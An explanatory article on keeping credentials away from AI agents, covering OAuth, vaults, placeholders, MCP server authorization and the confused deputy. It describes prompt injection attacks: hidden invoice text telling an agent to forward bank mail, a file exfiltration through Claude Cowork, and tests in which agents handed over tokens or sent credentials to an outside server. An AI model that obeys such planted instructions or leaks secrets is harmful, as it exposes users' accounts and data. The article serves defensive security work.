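# Credential isolation and least-privilege access for AI agents with connected accounts

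## How an assistant is given access to a user's accounts

Credential isolation means keeping the secrets that give access to a user's accounts away from programs that don't need them. Least-privilege access means giving a program only the access its task requires. Security engineers developed both ideas decades before AI assistants. They matter for assistants because products such as ChatGPT, Claude and OpenClaw can now read mail, edit files and change code in users' accounts with other companies, and each connection needs a credential that someone has to store.

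An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on the results. An *agent platform* is the product or service that runs the agent and manages its connections, such as ChatGPT. A *connected account* is an account at another service that the user has let the agent use.

Suppose a user connects an assistant to her Gmail, her Google Calendar, and the GitHub account where she keeps her code. She asks the assistant to find an invoice from a printing firm and add its due date to her calendar. The task requires one email and one new calendar entry. It requires nothing from GitHub, but her GitHub account stays connected while the assistant works.

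### The OAuth flow

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with giving a program the password to an account such as a mailbox. The program has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user can't limit how long that access lasts. The user can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

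OAuth is the standard by which a user lets one service act on an account at another without handing over a password. For the Gmail connection it works like this:

1. The user presses "Connect". The platform sends her browser to Google's sign-in server with the platform's own identifier, a return address, a random value for matching the reply to the request, and a list of scopes. A *scope* is a named category of permission. The scopes that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's Google apps include `gmail.modify` for Gmail and `calendar.events` for Google Calendar.
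2. Google signs the user in and shows her a consent screen with the permissions that the platform wants. She types her password on Google's page, so the platform never receives it.
3. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the return address with an *authorization code*, a string that works once. Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes.
4. The platform sends the code directly to Google, proves its own identity, and receives an *access token*: a string that lets its holder use the account within set limits, usually for a short time (an hour, in Hardt's sample response). It may also receive a *refresh token*, a longer-lived string for obtaining new access tokens.
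5. To read mail, the platform sends Gmail a request with the access token in it. Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and then answers.
6. Once the access token has expired, Gmail refuses it. The platform presents the refresh token to the sign-in server and gets a new access token, with the same scopes or narrower ones. The refresh token never goes to Gmail itself.
7. When the user no longer wants the connection, she revokes the grant, and the refresh token stops working.

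Only the code travels through the user's browser, where other software may be able to intercept it. Google sends the tokens directly to the platform so that they aren't exposed in the same way. A stolen code is of little use to a thief because the sign-in server ties it to one client and one return address, and a platform with its own secret must also present that secret. If anyone presents the same code twice, Hardt's standard requires the server to refuse the second attempt and advises it to cancel any tokens already issued for that code.

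In step 2, the user decides what access to grant, and the standard allows her to grant less than the platform requested. The server may issue a narrower scope, as long as it informs the client. For Google accounts, however, ChatGPT requires every permission it requests. If the user leaves one unticked, she sees a message that ChatGPT needs all of them, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells her to go back and choose "Select all". She can connect Calendar without Gmail, but she can't connect Gmail with only some of its permissions.

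Administrators of company workspaces have finer control. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT requests the Google scopes that the enabled actions need, so an administrator who switches off every action that depends on a scope removes the need for it. Google Workspace administrators can also block a scope, in which case users see an error when they connect or try the action.

Disconnecting an account is simple and stops the assistant's future access through it. It does not delete past conversations, saved files or saved memories, as OpenAI notes. If the assistant has quoted an invoice in a chat, for example, the quotation stays there.

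### Bearer tokens and API keys

The access token in step 5 is normally a *bearer token*. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The holder does not have to prove anything else. The platform adds a line to its request containing the word "Bearer" and the token, and Gmail decides based on that token. If somebody copies the token to another computer and sends the same line, the token check gives the same result.

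Some schemes require the caller to also prove possession of a secret cryptographic key, which makes a copied token useless by itself. Bearer tokens don't require this, so their safety depends on keeping them out of the wrong hands and having them expire quickly. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address, for example, because servers are very likely to log addresses.

An *API key* is an older, simpler way to grant access. A service issues a string to an account holder, who copies it into whatever program needs it, without a consent screen or an exchange of codes. Like a bearer token, the key works for anyone who has it. It often has no expiry date and allows everything the account can do, so a stolen key is usually more dangerous than a stolen token.

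The two overlap in real products. Our user could connect GitHub through the OAuth flow, or she could create a personal access token on GitHub's website and paste it into a configuration file. That token can have scopes and an expiry date, like an OAuth token, but she has to copy it by hand, like an API key. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar use an app-specific password, which is a separate password that the user generates at Apple for one program. She can cancel it without changing her main password, which removes one of Hardt's complaints, but the platform still holds a password.

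### Tool calls and connectors

So far the platform has a token and nothing to do with it. The model enters when the user types her request.

A language model produces text and can't contact Gmail by itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as a model calling tools repeatedly in a loop on a person's behalf. A *tool call* is one turn of that loop. The platform gives the model descriptions of the available tools, which might search mail, open a message or create a calendar event. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a mail search for "invoice" and the name of the printing firm. Ordinary software reads this request, calls Gmail with the access token attached, and puts the result into the model's *context*, the text the model works from. The model then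 requests the full message by its identifier, finds "payment due 30 October" in it, and requests a calendar event on that date.

That makes three tool calls, and the token appears in none of the text that the model reads or writes.

A *connector* is the component a platform uses to reach one outside service. OpenAI currently calls this an "app", and uses "plugin" for a package that can contain apps, written skills, or both. What a ChatGPT app can do depends on several separate settings. The provider's grant determines what the token allows. Workspace administrators can disable an app or some of its actions. ChatGPT's own app permissions range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to, for some apps, "Allow all actions". "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it.

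The app permissions control only when ChatGPT asks the user before using access it already has. OpenAI states that changing them neither adds nor removes access. If a user selects "Always ask" for Gmail, the token still grants the same access as before. To remove that access, she has to disconnect Gmail.

These connections have expanded over the past few months. ChatGPT has accepted several Google accounts in the same conversation since 28 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). This makes it easier to compare two calendars, but it also means that text from a personal inbox can sit in the same context as tools that act on a work account. Eligible users can set up tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message or GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code) arrives. These tasks pause at any action that needs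 approval until the user has reviewed it.

### Local and remote MCP servers

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format, so that developers could write a tool once and use it with many platforms instead of writing a separate connector for every pairing of platform and service. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol and often holds the credentials those tools need. When an agent connects, its software requests a list of tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and expected arguments, which the software passes to the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the descriptions are themselves outside instructions, because they must influence the model for it to learn how to use the tools.

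A *local* MCP server runs on the user's own computer. The agent's software usually starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the basic channels through which a program receives and sends text. A local GitHub server typically reads its credential from a configuration file or an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts.

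A *remote* MCP server runs on another machine, and the agent reaches it over the web. It may serve thousands of people, so it needs to know whose request it is handling, and here OAuth comes in again. One developer with a custom server gives a useful glimpse of this in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT MCP connector refreshes token on every tool call*. The server's logs showed ChatGPT registering itself, completing the code flow, and then using its new token to list the tools. (The developer had written in to complain. Despite healthy logs, ChatGPT could still open a fresh sign-in window when it called a tool.)

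A single tool call to a remote GitHub MCP server can use two credentials. ChatGPT uses one token to access the MCP server, and the server uses a separate credential to access GitHub. The security of this arrangement depends on how well the MCP server verifies the caller, and some servers don't verify the caller at all.

### Where the credential lies

Since possession is enough, it matters a great deal where copies of the credential are. There are four places to look.

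The worst way to give an assistant access to an account is to put the credential in the prompt. A user might paste her GitHub token into the chat, or a developer might write a key into the instructions that accompany every conversation. The model then has the entire string in its context, though a task such as finding an invoice doesn't require it. The model can repeat the string in an answer, or copy it into a web search or the arguments of an unrelated tool, and the string remains in the saved conversation.

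Usually the agent's own process holds the credential in its memory, in an environment variable or in a file. The model writes a request without the credential, and the surrounding code adds it and returns only the result to the model. This works as long as the agent has no tool that can read the credential from where it is stored. Coding agents generally have a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, and a single command can print every environment variable into the model's context. Christodorescu and colleagues include secret leaks from Devin, a coding agent, among their 11 case studies of attacks, and class them as failures of least privilege and of secure information flow.

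Moving the credential into a tool server takes it out of the agent's process. The model's context contains the tool's description, the arguments the model wrote, and the server's responses. The agent can no longer print the credential from its own environment variables, but a poorly written server can still leak it, for instance by copying a failed request into an error message. The protection also depends on where the server runs. A local server normally runs under the same user account as the agent, so the agent may well be able to open the server's configuration file with a shell command. It can't do this if the server runs on a remote machine.

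The last place is a *vault*, a service that stores credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the vault adds the token, forwards the request to Gmail, and passes the response back. Neither the model nor the agent's process ever holds the token. The agent still needs a way to identify itself to the vault, and a thief who copies that can have the vault make calls on their behalf.

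Auth0, a company that sells sign-in services, has a product called Token Vault. In the code shown in Auth0's *Handling Third-Party Access Tokens Securely in AI Agents*, the application calls a function, receives the access token, and adds it to the request itself. The model need not see the token, but the agent's process holds it at least for the length of the call. Auth0 is mainly concerned with whose token the agent receives. If a token store returns the token for any user identifier the code supplies, one wrong identifier gives the agent access to a stranger's mailbox. Auth0 compares this to giving the agent a single API key for every customer's data. Its remedy is to tie each lookup to a credential from the current user's session, so the code can't get another user's token just by supplying that user's identifier. Auth0 is describing its own product, but the flaw is real, and hiding the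 token from the model doesn't fix it.

A user of a hosted platform does not see these arrangements, but she can infer something about them. If ChatGPT can start a task when a message arrives while she is asleep, some credential for her mailbox must persist after the conversation in which she connected it, and it must be stored somewhere other than her own computer.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

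The usual standard for how much access an assistant should have is *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. The main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Limiting privileges also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses one.

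The invoice job falls well short of this standard. It needs to read one message, but `gmail.modify` lets its holder read the whole mailbox and write and send mail. The job doesn't need GitHub at all.

Part of the trouble is that the user approved the scopes when she connected the account, perhaps months before the invoice existed. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions at installation, while an agent's task exists only once the user has typed it. In their example, an agent has to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting site. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, with no other access to GitLab or to the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. By that point its context contains text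 from the issue page, which an outsider may have written, so the agent is a poor judge of what the new permissions should be. Wiping the context and starting again is safe but discards everything the agent has learned so far.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Gmail follows this in a sense, since it checks the token on every request, but the check can only establish whether the token covers the action, not whether the user wanted that particular email sent.

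Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier permission check, because permissions may have changed since. An access token is roughly such a stored result. Hardt allows the token to be either a reference that the service looks up or a record of the permissions themselves, with a signature that proves it is genuine. A service that looks up the reference can detect at once that the user has disconnected the assistant, but one that only verifies the signature will accept the token until it expires, which is a good reason to make it expire soon.

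### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but not whom it does it for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of this problem. It tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

Tymshare had a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write files in SYSX. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

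The customer never had access to the billing file. He supplied its name to the compiler, which had legitimate authority to open the file and used that authority on his behalf. A *confused deputy* is a program that is led in this way to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was relying on when it opened a file. Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program switch between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

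Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. He had none for BILL, so he could not have made the compiler write to it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same remedy for AI agents. I find the idea attractive in principle, but the invoice shows where it is awkward to apply.

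When an assistant's job is to find the right message, the user can't give it a capability for that message in advance. The assistant needs authority to search before anyone knows what it will find.

### Prompt injection

An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because its instructions and its data arrive in the same form. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, message or web page that an agent treats as an instruction. Suppose the printing firm's email contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages from the user's bank to some address. The mail tool returns the email, and the hidden text enters the model's context alongside the due date. If the model follows the instruction, it writes a request to send mail, the connector attaches a valid token, and Gmail accepts the request because the scope covers sending.

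Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents can't simply ignore every instruction they come across while working. An agent asked to summarize an issue may find that it depends on another issue, and a good agent will read that one too. In their view, this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Agents have trouble establishing where a piece of text in their context came from. Invoices are particularly difficult because they consist largely of instructions to the reader.

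Developers can train a model to resist such text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. A check that refuses 99% of improper requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can keep trying.

### Stealing a credential and using access without stealing it

An attacker who wants the user's mail has two quite different ways of getting it.

An attacker can copy the token from a log, a configuration file or a saved conversation and use it to send requests to Gmail from another computer. These requests don't go through ChatGPT, so its approval prompts never appear. Until the token expires or otherwise stops working, the attacker can do anything its scopes allow, including things the assistant has no tool for. A stolen refresh token can last much longer, but if the platform has its own secret, the attacker needs that too in order to use the token.

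An attacker can also misuse the access without taking the token, by planting an instruction in an invoice, running a program that calls the user's tool server, or signing in to the user's assistant account. In each case, a legitimate component makes the call with a legitimate credential. The attacker can use only the tools that component offers, and only while it is running. The platform also has a chance to require approval or detect unusual activity in its logs.

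Moving the token from the prompt to a vault makes it much harder to copy but doesn't prevent this kind of use, because the vault adds the token to a request for the bank's messages just as it does to a request for the invoice. Narrower scopes help against both copying and this kind of use, because Google enforces them no matter who sends the request.

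## A vault that keeps the token away from the agent

On 27 September 2026, researchers at Corvic AI ran code inside their company's own agent platform and had it look for the credentials that the platform was using on its behalf. The code could call GitHub as a signed-in user, but it didn't find the token in any of the places it searched. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe the tests and the product behind them, Corvic Security Vault. (The "tokens" of the title are the units of text that a language model processes, not access tokens.)

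Kenney and colleagues worry mainly about users who paste an API key into a chat, because the platform may then copy the key into the conversation history, logs, saved memories and generated code. With a vault, the key never enters the model's context, so the platform has nothing to copy. They acknowledge that this doesn't prevent misuse of the access itself.

### One request to GitHub

Corvic keeps a record for each connector. The record contains the service's address, some settings that aren't secret, the credential, and the name of the HTTP header in which the credential belongs. (A header is a labelled line at the top of a web request. The line that carries a bearer token has the label "Authorization".) A request to GitHub then goes like this:

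1. The agent's code starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. It receives the identifier of the GitHub connector but not the token.
2. The code prepares a request to `api.github.com/user`, which returns the account that a token belongs to. The request has no Authorization header.
3. The request passes through a trusted component outside the code's process. The destination matches the connector's declared host, so this component adds the token.
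4. GitHub checks the token as usual and answers, and the code receives the answer.

If the code sends a request to another host, the trusted component doesn't add the token. Auth0's Token Vault instead gives the token to the application's own code.

### The two experiments

Kenney and colleagues set out four properties that they say someone can test from inside the sandbox:

1. Code can't read the credential from its environment variables, from the requests it has prepared, or from the usual places on disk.
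2. The vault attaches the credential to requests for the declared host and to no others.
3. The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own. Machines rented from Amazon or Google can often obtain a credential from a special internal address, and code that reached this address might not need the vault's credential at all.
4. The platform manages each connector's state, type and scope centrally, and reveals only that information.

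One experiment used the GitHub connector, and the other used a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In each, the code could access only that connector, and the researchers set the expected outcome of every probe beforehand.

A search that finds no token proves little by itself, since the sandbox might have no network access or the vault might not be working. The researchers therefore included a positive control, an authenticated call to the declared host that had to succeed. For the negative controls, the code called echo services, which send back a copy of each request, and the copies had to contain no Authorization header. The code also called an unrelated API that requires a key, which had to return a missing-key error.

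GitHub returned the identity of an authenticated account although the code had supplied no credential. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, none with a suspicious name or a value that looked like a common type of token. The code looked for 12 credential files and found none. It also found no Authorization header in the request it had prepared for GitHub, which indicates that the vault adds the token outside the process. Three echo services returned no token. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no key, even though the GitHub connector was attached. Amazon's and Google's internal credential addresses did not answer within six seconds.

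All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. Because the probes were few and deliberately chosen, the researchers calculate no confidence interval and call the study a functional evaluation, not a certification. They were also evaluating their own company's product in their own account. None of the seven groups of probes covers the fourth property, central management.

The researchers did not test several plausible ways a token could leak. For example, a declared host might redirect a request to another host, or an attacker might control the declared host. They also did not verify the vault's encryption, its separation of customers or its administrative access. These matter a good deal in a service that stores many people's tokens, as the breach of the vault provider Composio showed.

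### The FRED connector

The authenticated call to FRED failed because the connector was set up to put the key in the Authorization header, but FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address. FRED returned an error saying the `api_key` was missing. Kenney and colleagues report this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. They scored whether a connector works separately from whether it leaks, so the failure doesn't count against the 16.

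The FRED experiment is weaker, though, because it had no successful authenticated call. FRED's reply proves that the sandbox had network access, but not that the vault was attaching the key to any request. The clean results from the echo services could mean that the vault withheld the key from the wrong hosts, or that it never used the key at all. Only the GitHub experiment has both controls, so the conclusion depends mostly on it.

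### Priority scores before and after

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum score of 25.

| Threat | Without vault | With vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
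| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These are judgments by experts who work for the vendor, not measured probabilities. The table gives only the products of likelihood and harm, so a reader can't tell whether the experts think the vault makes a successful injection less likely or less harmful.

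The vault does little for the over-privileged connector because it doesn't change what the token permits. If the token can delete a repository, the vault will attach the token to a request to delete one. Only narrowing the token's permissions at GitHub would help.

Indirect prompt injection, like the hidden text in the printing firm's email, can't extract a token that the agent doesn't hold, but it can still influence which calls the agent makes. To catch those calls, the system needs another safeguard, such as a fixed rule about permitted actions or a request for the user's approval.

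Kenney and colleagues write that these two threats change least, which isn't quite right by their own numbers, since injection falls 13 points and misconfiguration only 3. The over-privileged connector does have the smallest proportional drop, and the two threats have the highest remaining scores.

### Tokens that agent skills print

The largest drop in the table matters only if credentials are actually exposed to models. The best evidence on this concerns *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, usually with scripts the agent can run, that teach an agent to do a particular job. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the 170,226 on a public marketplace called SkillsMP.

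The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and source code for words and patterns associated with credentials. They kept the skills in which a credential seemed to flow into a network call, a log or a file, or whose instructions handled one suspiciously. They ran the remaining 3,156 skills in isolated containers with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each skill received fake credentials with a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to its source. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction planted in content it processed.

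Three reviewers then compared the behavior of each of the 1,427 suspicious skills with its description, because a skill that sends a weather service's key to that weather service is working as intended. They confirmed that 520 skills, about 3% of the full sample, leaked credentials. They classed 83 of these as malicious and 437 as vulnerable through carelessness.

Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 352 (80.5%) had a problem that Chen and colleagues call *information exposure*. Usually, a developer added a line to print a token while testing a script and forgot to remove it. On the developer's own machine, the token just appears on the screen, but an agent platform captures the script's output and puts it into the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token this way.

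The 80.5% is a share of the vulnerable skills. The 352 skills are about 2% of the whole sample. The true figure could well be higher, because the code analysis stops tracking a secret once a script copies it into another variable. All the skills came from one marketplace, and rates elsewhere may differ.

A token in the model's context also hasn't reached a stranger until someone extracts it, perhaps with a planted instruction or by reading the saved conversation. Chen and colleagues state that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution. This is hard to reconcile with their classification, in which 237 of the 437 vulnerable skills behaved normally on ordinary tasks and leaked when given the planted text.

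Even so, a vault is best at preventing this kind of accident. A script in Corvic's sandbox has no stored token to print, so a forgotten debugging line can't leak one. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms remove anything resembling a credential from a script's output before the model receives it. That would help too, but only if the platform recognizes the credential. Neither measure protects the credentials that developers had published in the source code of 107 skills, where anyone could copy them without running an agent.

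### Relying on the model to refuse

A platform could instead leave the token within the agent's reach and rely on the model not to reveal it. Okta, which sells identity-management software, tested this approach on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that can read files and run commands on a user's computer. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, found that the models behaved inconsistently. Claude models often detected suspicious requests and stayed cautious afterwards. Other agents revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files. One handed over a refresh token for a test Gmail account and then warned the user that this was unsafe.

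Kirk and Daly show with examples that such disclosures happen, but they don't report how often each outcome occurred. Their employer also sells the kind of access control they recommend. But their main conclusion, that agents "can't expose secrets they were never given," doesn't depend on how common the disclosures are.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. The instruction came from the user, so defenses that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping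 the credential file out of reach.

### Vaults on other platforms

Anthropic had already faced this problem in Managed Agents, its service for running developers' agents. In the first version, Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to inject an instruction that convinced Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the tokens out of the sandbox where the code ran. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes narrower tokens as the obvious remedy, but says they would have required an assumption about what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token.

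OAuth tokens for MCP servers are now stored in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy receives the call and a token identifying the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. For code repositories, Managed Agents instead uses the repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox. It also configures Git, the system programmers use to track and share changes to code, so that later transfers work without the agent handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain how this configuration prevents code in the sandbox from reading the token.

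Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable. For these, Managed Agents sets the variable to a *placeholder*, a meaningless string that the program puts into its request as if it were the key. The service replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves the sandbox, so a script that prints its environment prints only the placeholder. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists the Notion and Sentry command-line tools among those that work this way.

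The developer decides where the replacement can happen. A credential can be limited to a list of up to 16 hosts, according to Anthropic's API reference, or it can work with every host that the sandbox's network policy allows. The developer can also restrict the replacement to a request's headers or its body, but both are enabled by default.

Replacing the placeholder in request bodies as well as headers is risky because agents often build the body from content they are working on. A malicious document could tell the agent to copy the placeholder into a comment on an approved site. The site would then receive the real key in the comment, where other people may be able to read it. If replacement is limited to headers, the comment contains only the useless placeholder.

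Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* is frank about the limits of placeholders:

- Some services require a client to sign each request with a calculation based on the secret. A program in the sandbox has only the placeholder for this calculation, so the signature comes out wrong.
- Some programs exchange a stored secret for a temporary token. That token arrives in the sandbox unprotected, and a script could print it just as the Google Workspace skill did. Anthropic advises developers to do the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.
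- The service doesn't check that a credential works until a session uses it. A mistake like Corvic's with FRED would therefore first appear as an error in the middle of a task. FRED might be awkward here in any case, because the documented settings cover headers and bodies but not the web address.

Other designs follow a similar pattern. Docker keeps credentials on the host machine and gives its sandboxes a placeholder. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which a small proxy runs beside each agent's container and holds all the agent's keys. An audit there had found credentials in shell startup and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but can't read the keys, and the proxy limits the destinations, size and rate of requests.

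### Requests to approved hosts

For Claude in Slack channels, Anthropic describes three possible outcomes for an outgoing request. If a credential rule matches, the network boundary attaches the credential. If no rule matches but the host is on the list of allowed sites, the request goes out without a credential. The boundary blocks everything else. These rules determine where a credential can go, but an approved host may offer many functions, including some useful to an attacker.

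Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could steal files through Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work on a user's computer, even while the user's credentials stayed safe in the host computer's keychain. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the attacker's key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that lets a request through to its API only if it carries the session's own token. Anthropic now treats approving a host as granting access to everything that host can do.

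The real token can also get back into the sandbox if an approved service repeats the request's headers in an error message. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox that searches responses for the token and several encoded forms of it, and removes any matches before the agent receives the response. The sandbox passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks, though he too was testing his own system. He states that the sandbox controls which hosts the agent can contact but doesn't assess what the agent sends them.

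*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that does check this to some extent. The agent first asks for permission to make a particular kind of request. The broker then fixes the method, host and path, and checks that the body has the declared structure before adding the key. It also rejects authorization headers that the agent supplies, a rule that would probably have stopped the attacker's key in the Cowork case.

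In Jin and colleagues' tests of a prototype, agents with direct access to an API key revealed it every time they were prompted to, and agents behind the broker never did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. The researchers also prompted the agents to use the credential on unauthorized hosts and paths. No such request succeeded, even without the broker, so the experiment can't show whether the extra restrictions help prevent misuse.

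## Tool servers that do not check who is calling

A program that holds a credential and uses it on request should first check who is making the request. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,137 published MCP servers and classed 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure because they check a caller's authority only once, inconsistently, or not at all.

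The researchers call the underlying problem *caller identity confusion*. A user authorizes a server while using one program, and the server then uses that authorization for any other program that can reach it. In their scenario, the attacker waits until the user has signed in and then sends ordinary tool calls, without ever seeing a token or controlling the server. The server becomes a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. GitHub or Slack can't detect the misuse because the requests come from the usual server with a valid token.

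Huang and colleagues attribute the missing checks to the server's position between the account and a language model. In a conventional web service, the user signs in to an application, which passes the user's identity along with each request. A model often runs at another company and may keep no record of who is using it, so the developer of an MCP server can't rely on it to pass on an identity. Many developers therefore have the server store the result of one sign-in and use it for every later call. MCP's history probably contributes too. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, its designers had in mind a single application talking to a local server process. There was little reason to check who was calling when only one application could call.

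### Three patterns of authorization

The study describes three patterns. Some servers run any tool for anyone. Many check authority once and from then on rely on the saved credential or a record that the check succeeded. Fewer tie the authorization to the caller, so each new program must obtain its own.

Suppose the user runs a GitHub MCP server that accepts connections over HTTP, and her assistant uses it to read issues in a private repository. An unrelated script, perhaps installed along with a free utility, finds the server's address and sends the same request. The result depends on how the developer wrote the server:

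| Call, in order | No check | Cached check | Caller-bound check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, before the user signs in | Succeeds if the server already has a token | Fails | Fails |
| Assistant, after she signs in | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Script, second attempt | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Assistant again | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

With a cached check, the script fails until the user signs in for the assistant, and then it works. The one consent screen she saw asked whether the MCP server could use her GitHub account, and it couldn't have mentioned the script. With a caller-bound check, the script still fails after she signs in, because her approval covers only the assistant. This check doesn't help if hidden text in a GitHub issue misleads the assistant, because the resulting call comes from the approved caller.

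Huang and colleagues describe a Slack server from `redhat-ai-tools` that authenticates once, when it starts, with a powerful Slack token and reuses that authorization for every call. Anyone who can reach its tools can read and post messages under the account. They also describe servers that let any caller move the mouse, type, or take screenshots. A small Git server, `kjozsa_git-mcp`, passes a caller's arguments straight to the `git` command. Git lets its user choose which program to open as an editor, so a caller can choose a program of their own and run arbitrary commands on the machine. The researchers worked from source code and local tests and didn't attack any server in use.

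### How the researchers tested the servers

It isn't enough to search a server's code for the word "authorization". A developer may have written a check that protects some tools and misses others, or one that ignores who is calling. The researchers built a program called MCPAuthChecker that examines each tool separately:

1. It finds the server's tools. Developers register tools in many different ways, so MCPAuthChecker recognizes seven styles of registration and looks for the point where an incoming call starts to run the server's own code. It uses CodeQL, a system for querying source code as if it were a database.
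2. It follows the chain of function calls from that point to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. Along the way it looks for authorization checks. It records what credential each check uses, whether the check happens at startup or on every call, and whether the result depends on the caller.
3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, MCPAuthChecker starts the server and sends it test calls through a proxy. If a call completes the sensitive operation without a refusal or a sign-in prompt, it concludes that the stored authorization was sufficient.

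The live tests are needed because stored state can make code look safer than it is. Suppose the GitHub server's tool for creating an issue first checks whether a variable called `logged_in` is true. The sign-in function may have set that variable an hour ago for a different program, and the code alone doesn't show whose sign-in it was.

These tests are weaker than the sequence in the table above. A well-written server would also accept a second call from a program it had already approved, so a successful call doesn't by itself show that the server doesn't check who is calling. The direct test would repeat the call from a different program, without the first program's credentials. Huang and colleagues don't describe doing this, and they don't report how many servers they tested live.

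To measure errors, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript, and verified the list of tools by hand. MCPAuthChecker detected authorization with a recall of 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for the other two languages, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. The researchers attribute the misses to the variety of ways developers write authorization, which suggests that the program overlooked real checks. If so, the misses would make some servers that check authorization look insecure.

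### What the 46.4% includes

The paper's breakdown by category accounts for only 5,400 of the 6,137 servers, and it doesn't explain what happened to the other 737. Adding up its rows gives these totals:

| Finding by Huang and colleagues | Servers | Share of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct check on each call | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| No check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| One check, cached | 242 | 4.5% |
| Runtime check, partial or dependent on stored state | 1,639 | 30.4% |

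The three insecure groups add up to more than 2,846 because some servers fall into more than one, presumably when their tools behave differently.

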